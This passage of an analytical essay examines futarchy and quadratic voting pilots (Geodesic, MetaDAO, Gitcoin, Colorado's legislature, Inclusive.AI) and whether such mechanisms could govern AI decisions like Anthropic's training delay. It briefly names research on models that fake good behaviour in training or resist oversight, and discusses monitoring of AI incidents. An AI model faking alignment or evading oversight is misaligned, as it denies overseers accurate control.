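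Geodesic agreed that B would win. It kept the rule because people could easily see which project was ahead, and because it thought such cases were unlikely, since a small team can fairly easily post a paper within nine months. That was probably a reasonable choice for a trial of this size. Multiplying the later forecasts by the chance of a paper would easily fix the flaw. The trial shows that a cheap pilot can expose a flaw like this before anyone uses the rule for larger decisions.

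The markets chose three projects, on whether AI models that fake good behaviour in training keep their original goals, whether language models can monitor their own internal states, and whether models resist applying what they learn to tasks that humans can't oversee well. Geodesic left the markets for these projects locked until it could settle them, and cancelled the rest. Some of the locked markets may not settle until 2027, because a paper posted at the nine-month deadline has another year to gain citations.

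Even a complete set of results will show little about whether the markets chose well. If all three selected projects produce popular papers, the six rejected ones might have done even better, and if all three fail, the others might have failed too. Geodesic's plan did not include a randomly chosen project to compare with the winners. The results can only show whether the forecasts for the three projects were roughly right.

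The trial shows that a small company can use conditional markets to choose research projects, and that outsiders will examine the rules closely. It can't show that the markets beat the mentors' own judgement. The trial would have been more informative if the mentors had recorded their choices before seeing the prices, since a market that agreed with them every time would have added nothing.

### MetaDAO's binding decisions

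MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain, has used futarchy for decisions with far more money at stake, and it helps other projects raise money and govern themselves by futarchy too. Each proposal has two markets in the project's token, one that counts if the proposal passes and one that counts if it fails. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* explains that a proposal passes if the average price in the first market is high enough relative to the second. There is no later result to measure, so a trader who buys in the market that counts ends up owning tokens and hopes they will gain value.

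This system grew quickly in late 2025. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* records $3.6 million of trading on proposals in the fourth quarter, up from $205,000 in the third. The number of projects governed this way rose from two to eight. In October, the markets approved a sale of up to two million of MetaDAO's own tokens, which raised $10 million. According to Blockworks' *Ranger’s ICO starts today, and MetaDAO eyes a reset*, another approved proposal destroyed about 60,000 tokens worth $550,000 and moved most of the money available for trading to MetaDAO's own exchange system.

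The hardest test came in March 2026, when holders of Ranger Finance's token proposed to close the project's treasury and return the money. They accused the team, which had launched the project through MetaDAO, of misstating its 2025 revenue to attract investors. SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Liquidation Divides Opinions on Futarchic Markets* reports that the proposal passed after three days of trading, and $5.04 million was withdrawn from the treasury and trading pools for redistribution. Supporters saw this as proof that futarchy protects investors from a team that doesn't deliver. Critics thought poorly informed traders had forced a wasteful result.

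The Ranger decision shows that a futarchy market can take millions of dollars out of a team's control. The play-money trials could not have shown this, because nobody in them had so much to lose. But the Ranger traders faced an unusually easy question. If the proposal passed, each token would be worth roughly its share of a known amount of cash, so they only had to judge whether it would be worth more than that if the project continued. Traders would have no such cash value to rely on if a ministry were choosing between two school programmes.

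Even these decisions are not entirely automatic. Blockworks notes that any three of six designated people can together remove or cancel a proposal. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that futarchy based on token prices needs people to screen proposals, because someone can write a proposal so that its "pass" price rises without any benefit to token holders. If that is right, an organisation that adopts futarchy still has to decide whom to trust with a veto.

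MetaDAO's growth is weak evidence that its decisions were good. Its token rose more than fivefold on news of its new exchange system, and new projects accounted for much of the increase in the total value under futarchy. Investors may have liked the idea, the fundraising or the publicity. We can also observe prices only under the option that was chosen, so nobody knows what MetaDAO's token would have been worth without the $10 million sale, or what Ranger's holders would have received if the project had continued.

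By October 2026, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 blockchain organisations, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*. This is strong evidence that organisations can run futarchy with real money and binding results. There is also some evidence that traders use it as intended, since Ranger's investors used it against a team they no longer trusted. But showing that futarchy beats an ordinary token vote would require comparing the two on similar proposals. Almost all experience at this scale also comes from organisations whose members agree that a higher token price is good, and few public bodies have a goal that simple.

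### A simulation that could hardly fail

*Futarchy in decentralized science* (2025) tries to compare futarchy with voting, using ten past proposals from VitaDAO, a blockchain organisation that funds research on ageing. It estimates which choice futarchy would have favoured for each proposal. The estimate matched the organisation's actual decision in all ten cases.

The paper's researchers did not run any markets. For each proposal, they assigned one value to passing it and another to rejecting it, then assumed that futarchy would choose the higher. The value for passing came from what had happened. The value for rejecting was a cautious estimate of what would have happened otherwise. They describe four proposals in detail, all of which passed:

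| Proposal | Value if passed | Value if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Create new tokens to raise money | $4 million | $0.5 million |
| Fund a new drug company | 1 (it launched) | 0 |
| Hold regular elections for stewards | 0.8 on an index | 0.3 |
| Fund another drug company | $3.2 million and research milestones | 0 |

This method will nearly always favour passing a proposal that has already passed and produced something. It also leaves out a lot, as the drug company in the second row shows. Only 51.6% of the votes were in favour, so real traders might have been divided too. But the researchers could enter 1 and 0 because they already knew that the company had launched.

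The choice of proposals made disagreement even less likely. Each one needed a documented outcome, which a rejected proposal usually lacks. VitaDAO's voters rejected seven of 26 proposals between January 2024 and April 2025. Those rejections would have been a good place to look for mistakes that a market might have avoided.

The researchers checked their results by changing the values for rejection by 20% in either direction, and all ten matches held. This check could hardly have changed anything. A value of zero stays at zero, and a value of $0.5 million rises only to $0.6 million. Because the alternative is $4 million, the estimate would have to be eight times as high to reverse that choice.

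No result could have counted against futarchy, because the simulated traders knew how the projects would turn out. Agreement with the voters makes futarchy look compatible with the organisation's judgement. If one of the ten projects had been a disaster, the method would have favoured rejecting a proposal that the voters had passed, and futarchy would have looked better than the vote.

The researchers acknowledge that they knew the outcomes, that the exercise does not validate real markets, and that VitaDAO was a favourable case because it keeps good records. They still call the exercise a compelling proof of concept, which is too generous. It supports none of the four claims, because nobody traded and the comparison used hindsight.

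Their survey of 13 research organisations is more useful, because it suggests how few traders a real market might attract. Several of the organisations averaged only about 10 to 18 votes per proposal, and one proposal received six votes from roughly 470 token holders. Trading takes more time than voting, so a futarchy market in one of these organisations might have only a handful of traders, some of whom would probably have written the proposal.

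## Quadratic voting in a legislature and in AI panels

Futarchy needs traders who can forecast what a decision will do. In quadratic voting, people express only what they want and how much they want it, so no later event can prove the vote wrong. The method is easy to run because nobody has to wait for an outcome or settle a bet, and both state lawmakers and panels of people advising on AI models have tried it.

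### Why the price is squared

Suppose the residents of a town buy votes on a new park with money. One resident would gain $400 from the park and thinks each vote she buys has a 1% chance of changing the result, so each vote is worth $4 to her. If v votes cost v² dollars, the price of a little more influence rises at a rate of 2v, and she should stop when it reaches $4, at two votes. In general, someone who values an issue at u and thinks each vote changes the outcome with probability p will choose v to maximise p × u × v − v², which gives:

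v = pu / 2

A neighbour who would lose $100 from the park buys half a vote. With three such neighbours, the park wins by 2 votes to 1.5. In an ordinary vote, it would have lost three to one, although it is worth $400 to one person and costs the others a total of $300.

Other prices don't have this property. If every vote cost $3, the first resident would buy as many as she could afford and her neighbours would buy none. If v votes cost v³ dollars, someone who cared four times as much would buy only twice as many votes.

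The argument assumes that p is the same for everyone. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) drops that assumption. In its model, people choose between two options and pay for votes with money. Each voter knows how much the result matters to them, but only the general spread of everyone else's values. Lalley and Weyl proved that the expected loss from wrong decisions shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows.

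They also found that p is not quite equal. Most people buy votes nearly in proportion to what they stand to gain, but someone on the losing side who cares enormously may buy enough votes to reverse the result alone. The chance that the electorate includes such a person is roughly inversely proportional to its size, so this matters much less in a city than in a committee. The theorem does not specify how many voters are enough.

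### Credits instead of money

Most pilots give everyone the same number of voice credits, so that rich people can't buy more influence. This changes what the votes measure. Credits are worthless after the vote, so people have no reason to save any, and they weigh the issues only against each other. Someone with B credits, who thinks a vote is equally likely to matter on every issue, does best to cast this many votes on issue k:

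v_k = √B × u_k / √(u_1² + u_2² + …)

For example, Ana would gain $300 from a park and $400 from a library. With 100 credits, she buys six votes for the park and eight for the library. Ben would gain $3 and $4, and he buys the same votes. If they paid with money, Ana would buy a hundred times as many votes as Ben. Many people would prefer the version with credits because it gives everyone equal influence, but that is a different aim from maximising the total benefit.

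Lalley and Weyl's theorem doesn't cover this version, in which voters spread credits over several issues. Casella and Sanchez (2019), in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting. An Experiment on Four California Propositions*, noted that nobody had worked out how people would vote in equilibrium. A simple model suggests the result could still be efficient if voters treat their chance of changing the outcome as constant.

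Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, began to analyse quadratic voting with credits, which they said nobody had studied rigorously. They argued that the results for quadratic voting with money should carry over to a very large electorate, where people would want to spend so little that a fixed budget wouldn't limit them. But that argument applies poorly to credits, because people have no other use for them and so no reason to save them.

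A pilot with credits and a few dozen voters therefore lacks the payment and the large electorate that the theorem assumes. It can show whether people spend credits sensibly, but it cannot test the theorem.

### Extra identities and traded votes

Someone with 100 credits can buy 10 votes on one issue. If she splits the credits equally among four identities, she can buy 5 votes with each, for a total of 20. Dividing a fixed budget equally among m identities multiplies her votes by √m. In a pilot that gives 100 credits to everyone who signs up, four identities would get her 40 votes.

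False identities are a problem in ordinary elections too, which is why officials check who is voting. The quadratic rule is unusual because an attacker benefits from splitting her tokens among several accounts even if her total number of tokens stays the same. Under a rule of one vote per token, splitting them would gain her nothing.

*Concave is the New Linear* (2026) uses past votes in five blockchain organisations to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to match the honest voters. At Uniswap, an attacker would have needed about $75,000 spread over many accounts under a quadratic rule, compared with roughly $300 million under one vote per token. The quadratic rule would have made an attack more than a thousand times cheaper in all five organisations. These figures assume that no more honest members would have turned out to resist the attack.

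Real people can get a similar advantage by trading votes. Suppose Ana cares only about project A and Ben only about project B. If each spends 100 credits on their favourite, each project gets ten votes. If they agree to split their credits evenly between the two, each casts about seven votes for each project, so both projects get about 14. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) derives this gain, a factor of √2, for a grant programme at Optimism in which voters could not create extra accounts. By the same arithmetic, ten friends with ten favourite projects could more than triple the votes for each project, and their ballots would look like those of people who sincerely liked all ten.

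### Gitcoin, where money was at stake

The best evidence on how people exploit these weaknesses comes from quadratic funding, which uses the same arithmetic to divide money among projects. Each project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A single donation of $100 produces $100, but four donations of $25 produce (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)², or $400, and sponsors pay the other $300. If the sponsors' money runs short, every project's subsidy shrinks in proportion.

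*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) proposed quadratic funding and called collusion and fraud the method's central vulnerabilities. The crowdfunding platform Gitcoin has since used the method in many rounds of grants, mostly for open-source software. In *Gitcoin Grants Round 9* (2021), Buterin reported that the round offered $500,000 in matching money and attracted over 12,000 contributors, but that over 15% of the contributions were probably fraudulent. Many of these came from clusters of accounts that a few people seemed to control. Buterin was surprised that serious attempts at fraud had taken so long to appear.

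An organiser who applied the 95% upper bound to the eight earlier rounds would have put the chance of a serious attack at no more than 31% per round. But the calculation assumes that the chance stays the same, and here it probably rose as the platform grew. The problem then persisted, according to Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief*:

| Round | Estimated share of accounts that were fake | Share of accounts flagged as fake |
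|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| 12 | 16.4% | 27.9% |
| 13 | 14.1% | About 12% |
| 14 | 22.1% | 35.8% |

Gitcoin stopped flagged accounts from influencing the matching money. In Round 14 it flagged 16,073 accounts but estimated that only about 9,900 were fake, so at least 6,000 of the flagged accounts probably belonged to honest donors. To save money, it had cut human reviews from 12,000 to 3,000. Optimism also had to remove thousands of suspected bots from its futarchy contest, but its organisers were deciding who could forecast, whereas Gitcoin's were in effect deciding who could vote.

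Buterin pointed out that the detection methods had to stay secret, or attackers would adapt to them. The result of a round therefore depends partly on the judgement of a small group whose methods outsiders can't fully check, which isn't apparent from the formula alone.

Many of the people with several accounts in Round 14 hoped that projects would later reward their donors with valuable tokens, and were not trying to direct the matching money. This motive came from outside the mechanism, as did Google's interest in open access in the 2008 spectrum auction. In Round 9, one project had hinted in chat rooms that it had a Gitcoin grant and would be issuing a token. Nobody had promised anything, so the organisers could hardly call it a bribe. Buterin's long-term solution was to encrypt contributions so that donors could not prove which projects they had supported, much as a secret ballot makes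 it hard to buy votes.

The formula can also go wrong when everyone is honest. In *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) proved that quadratic funding gives too much to a project if its donors care about each other's benefit as well as their own. In their example, a project that helps one person with many loyal friends competes for a limited pool with a project that helps two people. As the number of friends grows, the first project's share of the pool approaches 100%. Six of the eight volunteer organisers they interviewed complained that the method favoured popular projects.

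Weyl helped invent both quadratic voting and quadratic funding, so he had little reason to exaggerate their faults. He and his colleagues designed a formula that gives more weight to agreement between people from different groups. Organisers used it, alone or blended with the original formula, in 32 of the 38 rounds after its introduction in late 2023. One organiser complained that it penalises people who independently reach the same conclusion, and half of the organisers worried that it gave people less reason to take part.

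Gitcoin has since become less committed to any one method. Its October 2025 round distributed about $1.8 million through six funding mechanisms, according to Gitcoin.

### Four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez tested whether quadratic voting leads to better decisions than majority voting. In May 2016, they recruited 647 Californians online and asked them about four proposals that might appear on the state ballot. These covered bilingual teaching, police checks on immigration status, teacher tenure and public votes on large building projects. Participants said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the proposals according to importance.

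About half the participants then used a simplified form of quadratic voting, and the researchers kept 313 of their responses. (The others tested storable votes, a system that gives everyone one bonus vote.) Each person chose between four votes weighted 1 each, three weighted 1.2, two weighted 1.5, or one weighted 2. As in full quadratic voting, people who concentrated their votes had less total weight. For each proposal that passed, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation that supported it.

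Voters followed the theory only loosely. In the researchers' statistical model, about half of their choices among the four types of ballot did not fit the pattern of their points. But once voters had chosen a type, they usually spent their votes on the proposals they had rated most important.

Quadratic and majority voting gave the same result on all four proposals. On immigration, the majority vote was 136 to 130 against, and the quadratic vote was 124.6 to 124.4 against. Opponents had also assigned more points to the issue than supporters had, so quadratic voting nearly reversed a decision that was correct by the experiment's own measure.

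Each person made a single choice covering all four proposals, so Casella and Sanchez treated the result as one observation. To get more, they drew 313 people at random from the sample, allowing repeats, 10,000 times. They calculated the results under four assumptions about how people vote, one of which used the votes people had actually cast. Opinions on immigration differed by chance between the two halves of the experiment, so they repeated the exercise with adjusted samples. The table gives averages across the four assumptions. The possible gain is the difference in welfare, measured in points, between deciding every proposal at random and always choosing the side with more points.

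| | Original samples | Adjusted samples |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations in which a minority won at least one proposal | 30% | 38% |
| Share of the possible gain under majority voting | 95% | 91% |
| Share of the possible gain under quadratic voting | 98% | 98% |
| Simulations with a minority victory in which welfare fell | 31% | 17% |

On average, quadratic voting did slightly better, but the difference in the original samples was not statistically significant. The method is designed to let a minority win when its members care a great deal. Yet in the original samples, nearly a third of the simulations in which a minority won left people worse off overall than a majority vote would have. These mistakes are most likely when the two sides care roughly equally.

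The 10,000 simulations all use the same 313 people in different combinations. The measure of welfare also gives everyone 100 points, so it treats Ana and Ben as having the same amount at stake and can't capture the main difference between credits and money.

The researchers also simulated giving everyone an ordinary vote on each proposal alongside their quadratic votes. This made harmful minority victories much rarer, with little if any effect on average welfare. Organisers of future pilots could easily copy this change.

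### Colorado's spending bills

In spring 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives had more than 100 bills competing for about $40 million. The year before, they had tried a simpler poll that gave each member 15 votes for 15 different bills. Chris Hansen, who led the House Appropriations Committee, told The Colorado Sun that the poll had produced "this big blob" of bills with similar totals.

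The caucus tried quadratic voting after a friend introduced Hansen to Weyl. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*, 41 lawmakers each received 100 tokens to spend on 107 bills. Nobody spent all 100 on one bill. A bill on equal pay for women came first by a wide margin, and Hansen reported a clear separation between the favourites and the rest. The magazine wrote that the method had passed its first real political test "with flying colors".

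*Quadratic Voting in Colorado*, written by RadicalxChange, the foundation that Weyl helped launch to promote such ideas, describes how the method then spread to state agencies in 2020. A task force on mental health and addiction considered 19 proposals and found strong support for a new state agency, which the governor endorsed. The governor's office did not adopt some of the other results. Democrats in both chambers held polls using the method in 2021, Republicans in the state Senate joined them in 2022, and Democrats in both chambers used it again in 2023.

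That July, the Public Trust Institute, a conservative group, sued. Lawmakers had been voting through private links, and RadicalxChange had sent them the totals and destroyed the individual ballots. In January 2024, the Denver District Court ruled in *Order re* (2024) that this broke the state's open-meetings law. The lawmakers argued that the poll was only a snapshot of opinion, since every bill still had to go through public hearings and votes. Judge David Goldberg found that the law covers the process of making policy as well as the final decision, and that the lawmakers had adopted a position by secret ballot when they ranked the bills. He called quadratic voting a useful and lawful tool, but barred lawmakers from using it without full transparency.

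The ruling ends the anonymity that Hansen thought helped lawmakers express their real preferences without political pressure. Public ballots also make vote trading less risky, because two lawmakers who agree to support each other's bills can each check that the other kept the bargain. Five years of anonymous polls are therefore weak evidence of how quadratic voting would perform with public ballots, the only lawful version.

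The case also complicates the distinction between advisory and binding use, because a result that leaders can overrule may still carry enough weight for people to fight over it. RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature* describes the polls as non-binding. But Roberts, in *Lawmakers’ use of anonymous ‘quadratic voting’ system violates Colorado’s open meetings law*, cites a local radio report that by 2022 the polls had become part of how the legislature made decisions. Some lawmakers whose bills had died were alarmed.

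### A clear ranking or a good one

Hansen said the 2019 poll gave "a better signal with less noise", meaning that the totals were further apart than in 2018. This solved a problem for leaders who had to choose. But a clear ranking doesn't by itself make the choices better, since a lottery would also produce one.

The vote totals may have been more spread out in 2019 partly because a lawmaker could give a bill up to ten votes, compared with at most one in 2018. The bills and the politics had also changed. Republicans controlled the Senate in 2018, but in 2019 Democrats controlled both chambers and could fund almost any of their priorities.

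The ranking also did not list the bills in order of importance. Two of the most significant proposals of the session, on sports betting and taxpayer refunds, received relatively few votes. Hansen believed that his colleagues had sensibly saved their tokens because those bills would get funding anyway. The formula predicts this behavior, since even someone with a very high u should buy almost no votes if p is close to zero. If Hansen was right, the lawmakers understood the mechanism well, and because they did, a leader could not read the totals as a list of what mattered most to them. Checking his explanation would require comparing each lawmaker's ballot with what that lawmaker wanted and expected.

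How much the poll changed is also unclear. Hansen said that many of the bills would undoubtedly have received money under any procedure, and leaders funded some low-ranked bills that they considered essential. Senate Democrats avoided quadratic voting that year because they were worried about software glitches, and ranked their favourites instead. Rachel Zenzinger, who led the Senate's appropriations committee, thought the ranking had produced a similar outcome more easily. The two chambers had different members, so comparing them can't show which method was better, but the simpler alternative apparently worked.

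Colorado's experience is good evidence that busy politicians can use quadratic voting and will choose to use it again. Repeated use is stronger evidence than one enthusiastic trial, since the novelty had presumably worn off by 2023. But lawmakers may have kept it because it saved time or spared leaders an argument, and neither reason would show that it put the money where it did the most good.

### A panel on political video

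Sharma and colleagues ran a more controlled test of quadratic voting, using their platform, Inclusive.AI, to ask 114 Americans how an AI model should interpret political videos. Participants considered GPT-4's account of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, discussed it with a chatbot and then with each other, and had 48 hours to vote on four options. The model could stay as it was, give more specific facts, include a way for users to send feedback, or analyse the speakers' emotions.

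The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups of about 30. Two groups used quadratic voting and two used weighted voting, in which each token counts as one vote. For each voting method, one group had the tokens divided equally among its members, and in the other a fifth of the people held 80% of the tokens.

Quadratic voting greatly reduces the effect of that unequal split. In a group of 30, six people would hold 80% of the tokens, and each would have 16 times as many as each of the other 24. Those six would control 80% of the votes under weighted voting. With quadratic voting, they would control half, because each would have only four times as many votes as an ordinary member if everyone put all their tokens on a single option of their choice.

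The table gives the average share of their own tokens that people spent on each option.

| Group | More facts | Emotions | Feedback | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 43% | 26% | 15% | 8% |
| Quadratic, unequal tokens | 33% | 31% | 22% | 12% |
| Weighted, equal tokens | 39% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Weighted, unequal tokens | 40% | 24% | 19% | 14% |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the voting method significantly influenced outcomes. These figures don't support that, because all four groups ranked the options in the same order. The largest gap, between 43% and 33% for the option of more facts, is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance in groups this small. The averages also weight everyone equally, regardless of how many tokens they held, so they are not the vote totals and can't be used to measure how much power the large holders had.

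The figures suggest that people were not voting strategically. Under weighted voting, someone who only wanted to affect the result should put every token on one option. If everyone in the equal group had done this, individual shares for the most popular option would have varied more than twice as much as they did. Most people seem to have used their tokens to describe their opinions, though the rule gave them no reason to. If they approached the quadratic vote in the same way, their moderate ballots are not evidence that the quadratic rule restrained them.

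All four groups were fairly satisfied with the process, with average ratings between 3.89 and 4.17 out of 5. The group with quadratic voting and unequal tokens had the highest average. People who had quadratic voting or equal tokens were less worried about unexpected outcomes, and those with equal tokens rated political equality higher. The difference in equality ratings is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is unsurprising that people with equal power considered the process more equal. Each participant tried only one version, and people can consider a vote fair even if it leads to a bad decision.

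*Inclusive.AI*, an earlier experiment by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, asked people with disabilities and people from poorer parts of the world how an image generator should handle stereotypes. Groups using different voting rules did choose different winners, and participants rated quadratic voting with equal tokens as the most democratic. But because different people voted under each rule, the difference in winners may reflect the people rather than the rules.

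Some participants in the political video study doubted that developers would act on their votes, and no developer had agreed to do so. Everyone received $30 whatever the result. Nobody had a reason to invent extra identities or trade votes, though a political campaign might have one if the vote decided how a widely used chatbot described its candidate.

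## What AI governance decisions involve that pilots leave out

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, announced a decision with far more at stake than how a model describes a political debate. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

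Anthropic's leaders made this decision without a market or a public vote. If they had used futarchy, they would have run one conditional market on what would happen if pretraining began in November and another on what would happen if it began in January.

### What the market would measure

Optimism's forecasters predicted the growth of deposits, which anyone could look up. The training delay could have several effects, and each needs its own contract.

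| Measure | What it would capture | When it could settle | Who would know first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share price | Investors' expectations of profit | Within weeks | Anthropic's staff |
| Theft of the model's weights | Security | After a year or two, if anyone notices the theft | The thief |
| Serious incidents involving the model | Alignment and safeguards | A year or so after release | Anthropic |
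| The date when AI can do all AI research | The pace of progress | Perhaps 2027, perhaps much later | The leading AI companies |

The share price is the easiest measure to use, but the furthest from what Anthropic was trying to achieve. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news. Amodei announced several other things in the same essay, including principles for AI legislation, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the delay. The shares had also fallen below $83 the week before, so they had already recovered by at least 10% when the essay came out.

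Prices can also reverse quickly. After the American government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a contract that tracks the company's value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two (Astral Codex Ten, *Mantic Monday*). A rule that used the price during the dip would have recorded a loss of about $75 billion that traders soon reversed.

Counting incidents is closer to the purpose of the delay, but the count depends on how well incidents are monitored. If Anthropic used the six weeks to build better monitoring, it might find more incidents even though the model was safer. It could also choose which ones to publish. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Amodei wants a law that would require companies to disclose serious ones.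 Without such a law, traders would be betting partly on how many incidents Anthropic would disclose.

The word "pause" is open to dispute, so a trader could predict exactly what Anthropic would do and still lose money over the wording of the question. On 10 October, Polymarket's traders put the chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month at 40%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). An older question on Metaculus, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, counted only an announcement that a company was pausing all runs above a certain size for safety reasons, however briefly. Anthropic delayed one run. StanislavKrym calls that a pause in a headline, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes pausing AI development as infeasible and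 undesirable.

More money doesn't prevent these disputes. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran was stuck because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent", as Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*. Traders could at least read news of the agreement, whereas outsiders have far less information about a disputed event inside an AI company.

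### A forecast of two or three days

The market would have to improve on an existing forecast. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how far the delay would push back dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median of only two to three days and thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

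The six-week delay slows AI progress by only a few days in this model because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland expects a larger effect from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help develop better ones. He estimates that keeping to this rule throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The results are broadly consistent, but both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so the second only weakly confirms the first.

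An effect of two or three days would be very hard to detect with a market. Suppose the date when dangerous capabilities arrive follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of six months, and a contract pays $1 if they arrive by a certain day. Moving the curve by two and a half days changes the contract's value by half a cent at most. To profit from a half-cent error in the price, a trader would have to tie up about 50 cents for perhaps a year, which costs 2 cents at 4% interest. After two months, traders on Manifold had corrected less than half of a distortion ten times as large.

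Six months may be too narrow a range. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Until then, even the one who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds largely because METR, which evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. One uncertain estimate therefore moved the expected date by about a year, more than a hundred times the effect of the training delay.

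The estimate of two to three days may still be right, and a simulation is probably a better tool than a market for estimating such a small effect. But no one could check the estimate against later events. Detecting a difference of two and a half days when the standard deviation is six months would take about 81,000 histories with the delay and 81,000 without it, according to the formula for comparing two mechanisms.

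The estimate also measures only pace, while Anthropic's stated aims were security and alignment. If the extra weeks prevent a rival government from stealing the weights, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it doesn't slow progress at all. Someone who judges the whole decision by the two to three days is counting only the effect that is easiest to model. A futarchy market that used the same measure would build this mistake into the decision.

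### Long waits and rare harms

If training and testing take until the middle of 2027 and the contract counts serious incidents in the first year after release, traders won't learn whether they were right until the middle of 2028. Google's traders took about two and a half years to lose most of their optimism, even though they got new results every quarter. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, AI systems could be doing all of Anthropic's research before its traders learn the result of their first bet.

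The organisers of a grant contest can track the projects they turn down. After Optimism's forecasters rejected some projects, anyone could look up how much those projects had grown without a grant. The model that Anthropic would have started training in November does not exist, so nobody can compare it with the January model. If the January model turns out to be safe, the November one might have been just as safe, and if the January model causes serious harm, the November one might have been worse.

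Studying more cases would help only if the harm were common. Suppose delaying a training run halves the chance of a disaster, from 1% to 0.5%. That would be an excellent reason to delay, yet in 199 cases out of 200 the delay would make no visible difference. Detecting the improvement with 80% power would take about 4,700 training runs with a delay and as many without one.

The harm may also be impossible to undo. If a bad mechanism could do a thousand times as much harm as a good one would do good, then under the earlier rule, adoption is justified only if the probability that the mechanism is good exceeds 0.999. No realistic number of pilots would raise the probability that high. Anyone who relies on a market for such a decision would need other reasons to trust it, such as a well-tested theory of how traders behave, and would also need people with the power to overrule it.

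### Who knows, and who can trade

Anthropic's leaders knew about the delay before they announced it, and some of them presumably knew how good the company's security was. In theory, the market would benefit most from their trades, partly because those trades would reduce the selection problem. That problem would be serious here because Anthropic has promised to extend the delay if necessary. A long delay would therefore suggest that something was wrong, and traders would price the January option lower even if waiting helped.

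Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market less than two weeks before the announcement. An internal prediction market on its next model would give inside information to every employee who could see the prices. Google kept advertising revenue out of its own internal markets for this reason. In a public market, employees who can trade profit at the expense of outsiders and leak the company's plans through the price. If employees are barred from trading, the price reflects what outsiders have guessed from blog posts.

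Outsiders may not be able to tell which option the company took. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the weeks of the delay on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. Either commenter could be right. Conditional markets work only if everyone agrees on which condition came true, and here that condition depends on the internal schedule of a company with an interest in the answer.

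To solve the general problem, Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. They could check that a delay was real and settle contracts about it. They would have to agree not to trade, since an evaluator with money on a result is no longer independent. The organisers of the pilots so far didn't need such evaluators because they could settle most questions from public records.

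### Who could make the result binding

MetaDAO's decisions took effect because software controlled the money. A blockchain can't stop Anthropic from starting a training run, so someone at the company has to obey the decision, or a government has to make the company obey.

Amodei compares independent monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. In a longer article, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. The point about penalties also applies to a market that a company sets up for itself. If the price favoured a year's delay, the company could cancel the market, and no outsider could stop it. A pilot in which the company follows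 a recommendation that requires little sacrifice is weak evidence that it would follow one that requires a lot.

A result that binds one company also leaves its rivals free to carry on as before. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July of that year, argues that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow them all together. Optimism could learn something useful about its grants without other blockchains cooperating, but the effect of a delay at Anthropic would depend heavily on what OpenAI, Google and Chinese companies did in the meantime.

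Governments could require all companies within their borders to comply. Amodei's essay proposes that the American government be able to block releases and internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secretive decisions. Lifland supports the power but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable because no one can measure the risks well. A market price might inform such a judgement but would be a poor substitute for one, because a company whose training run has been blocked will want reasons, which a price doesn't provide.

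It is also unsettled which government would hold this power. Lotz reports that American states have led on AI regulation while the federal government debates whether to override them. Colorado's lawmakers used quadratic voting for five years before a court found that their secret ballots broke the law, so even a mechanism that people like can be used for years while its legality is uncertain.

### When manipulation pays

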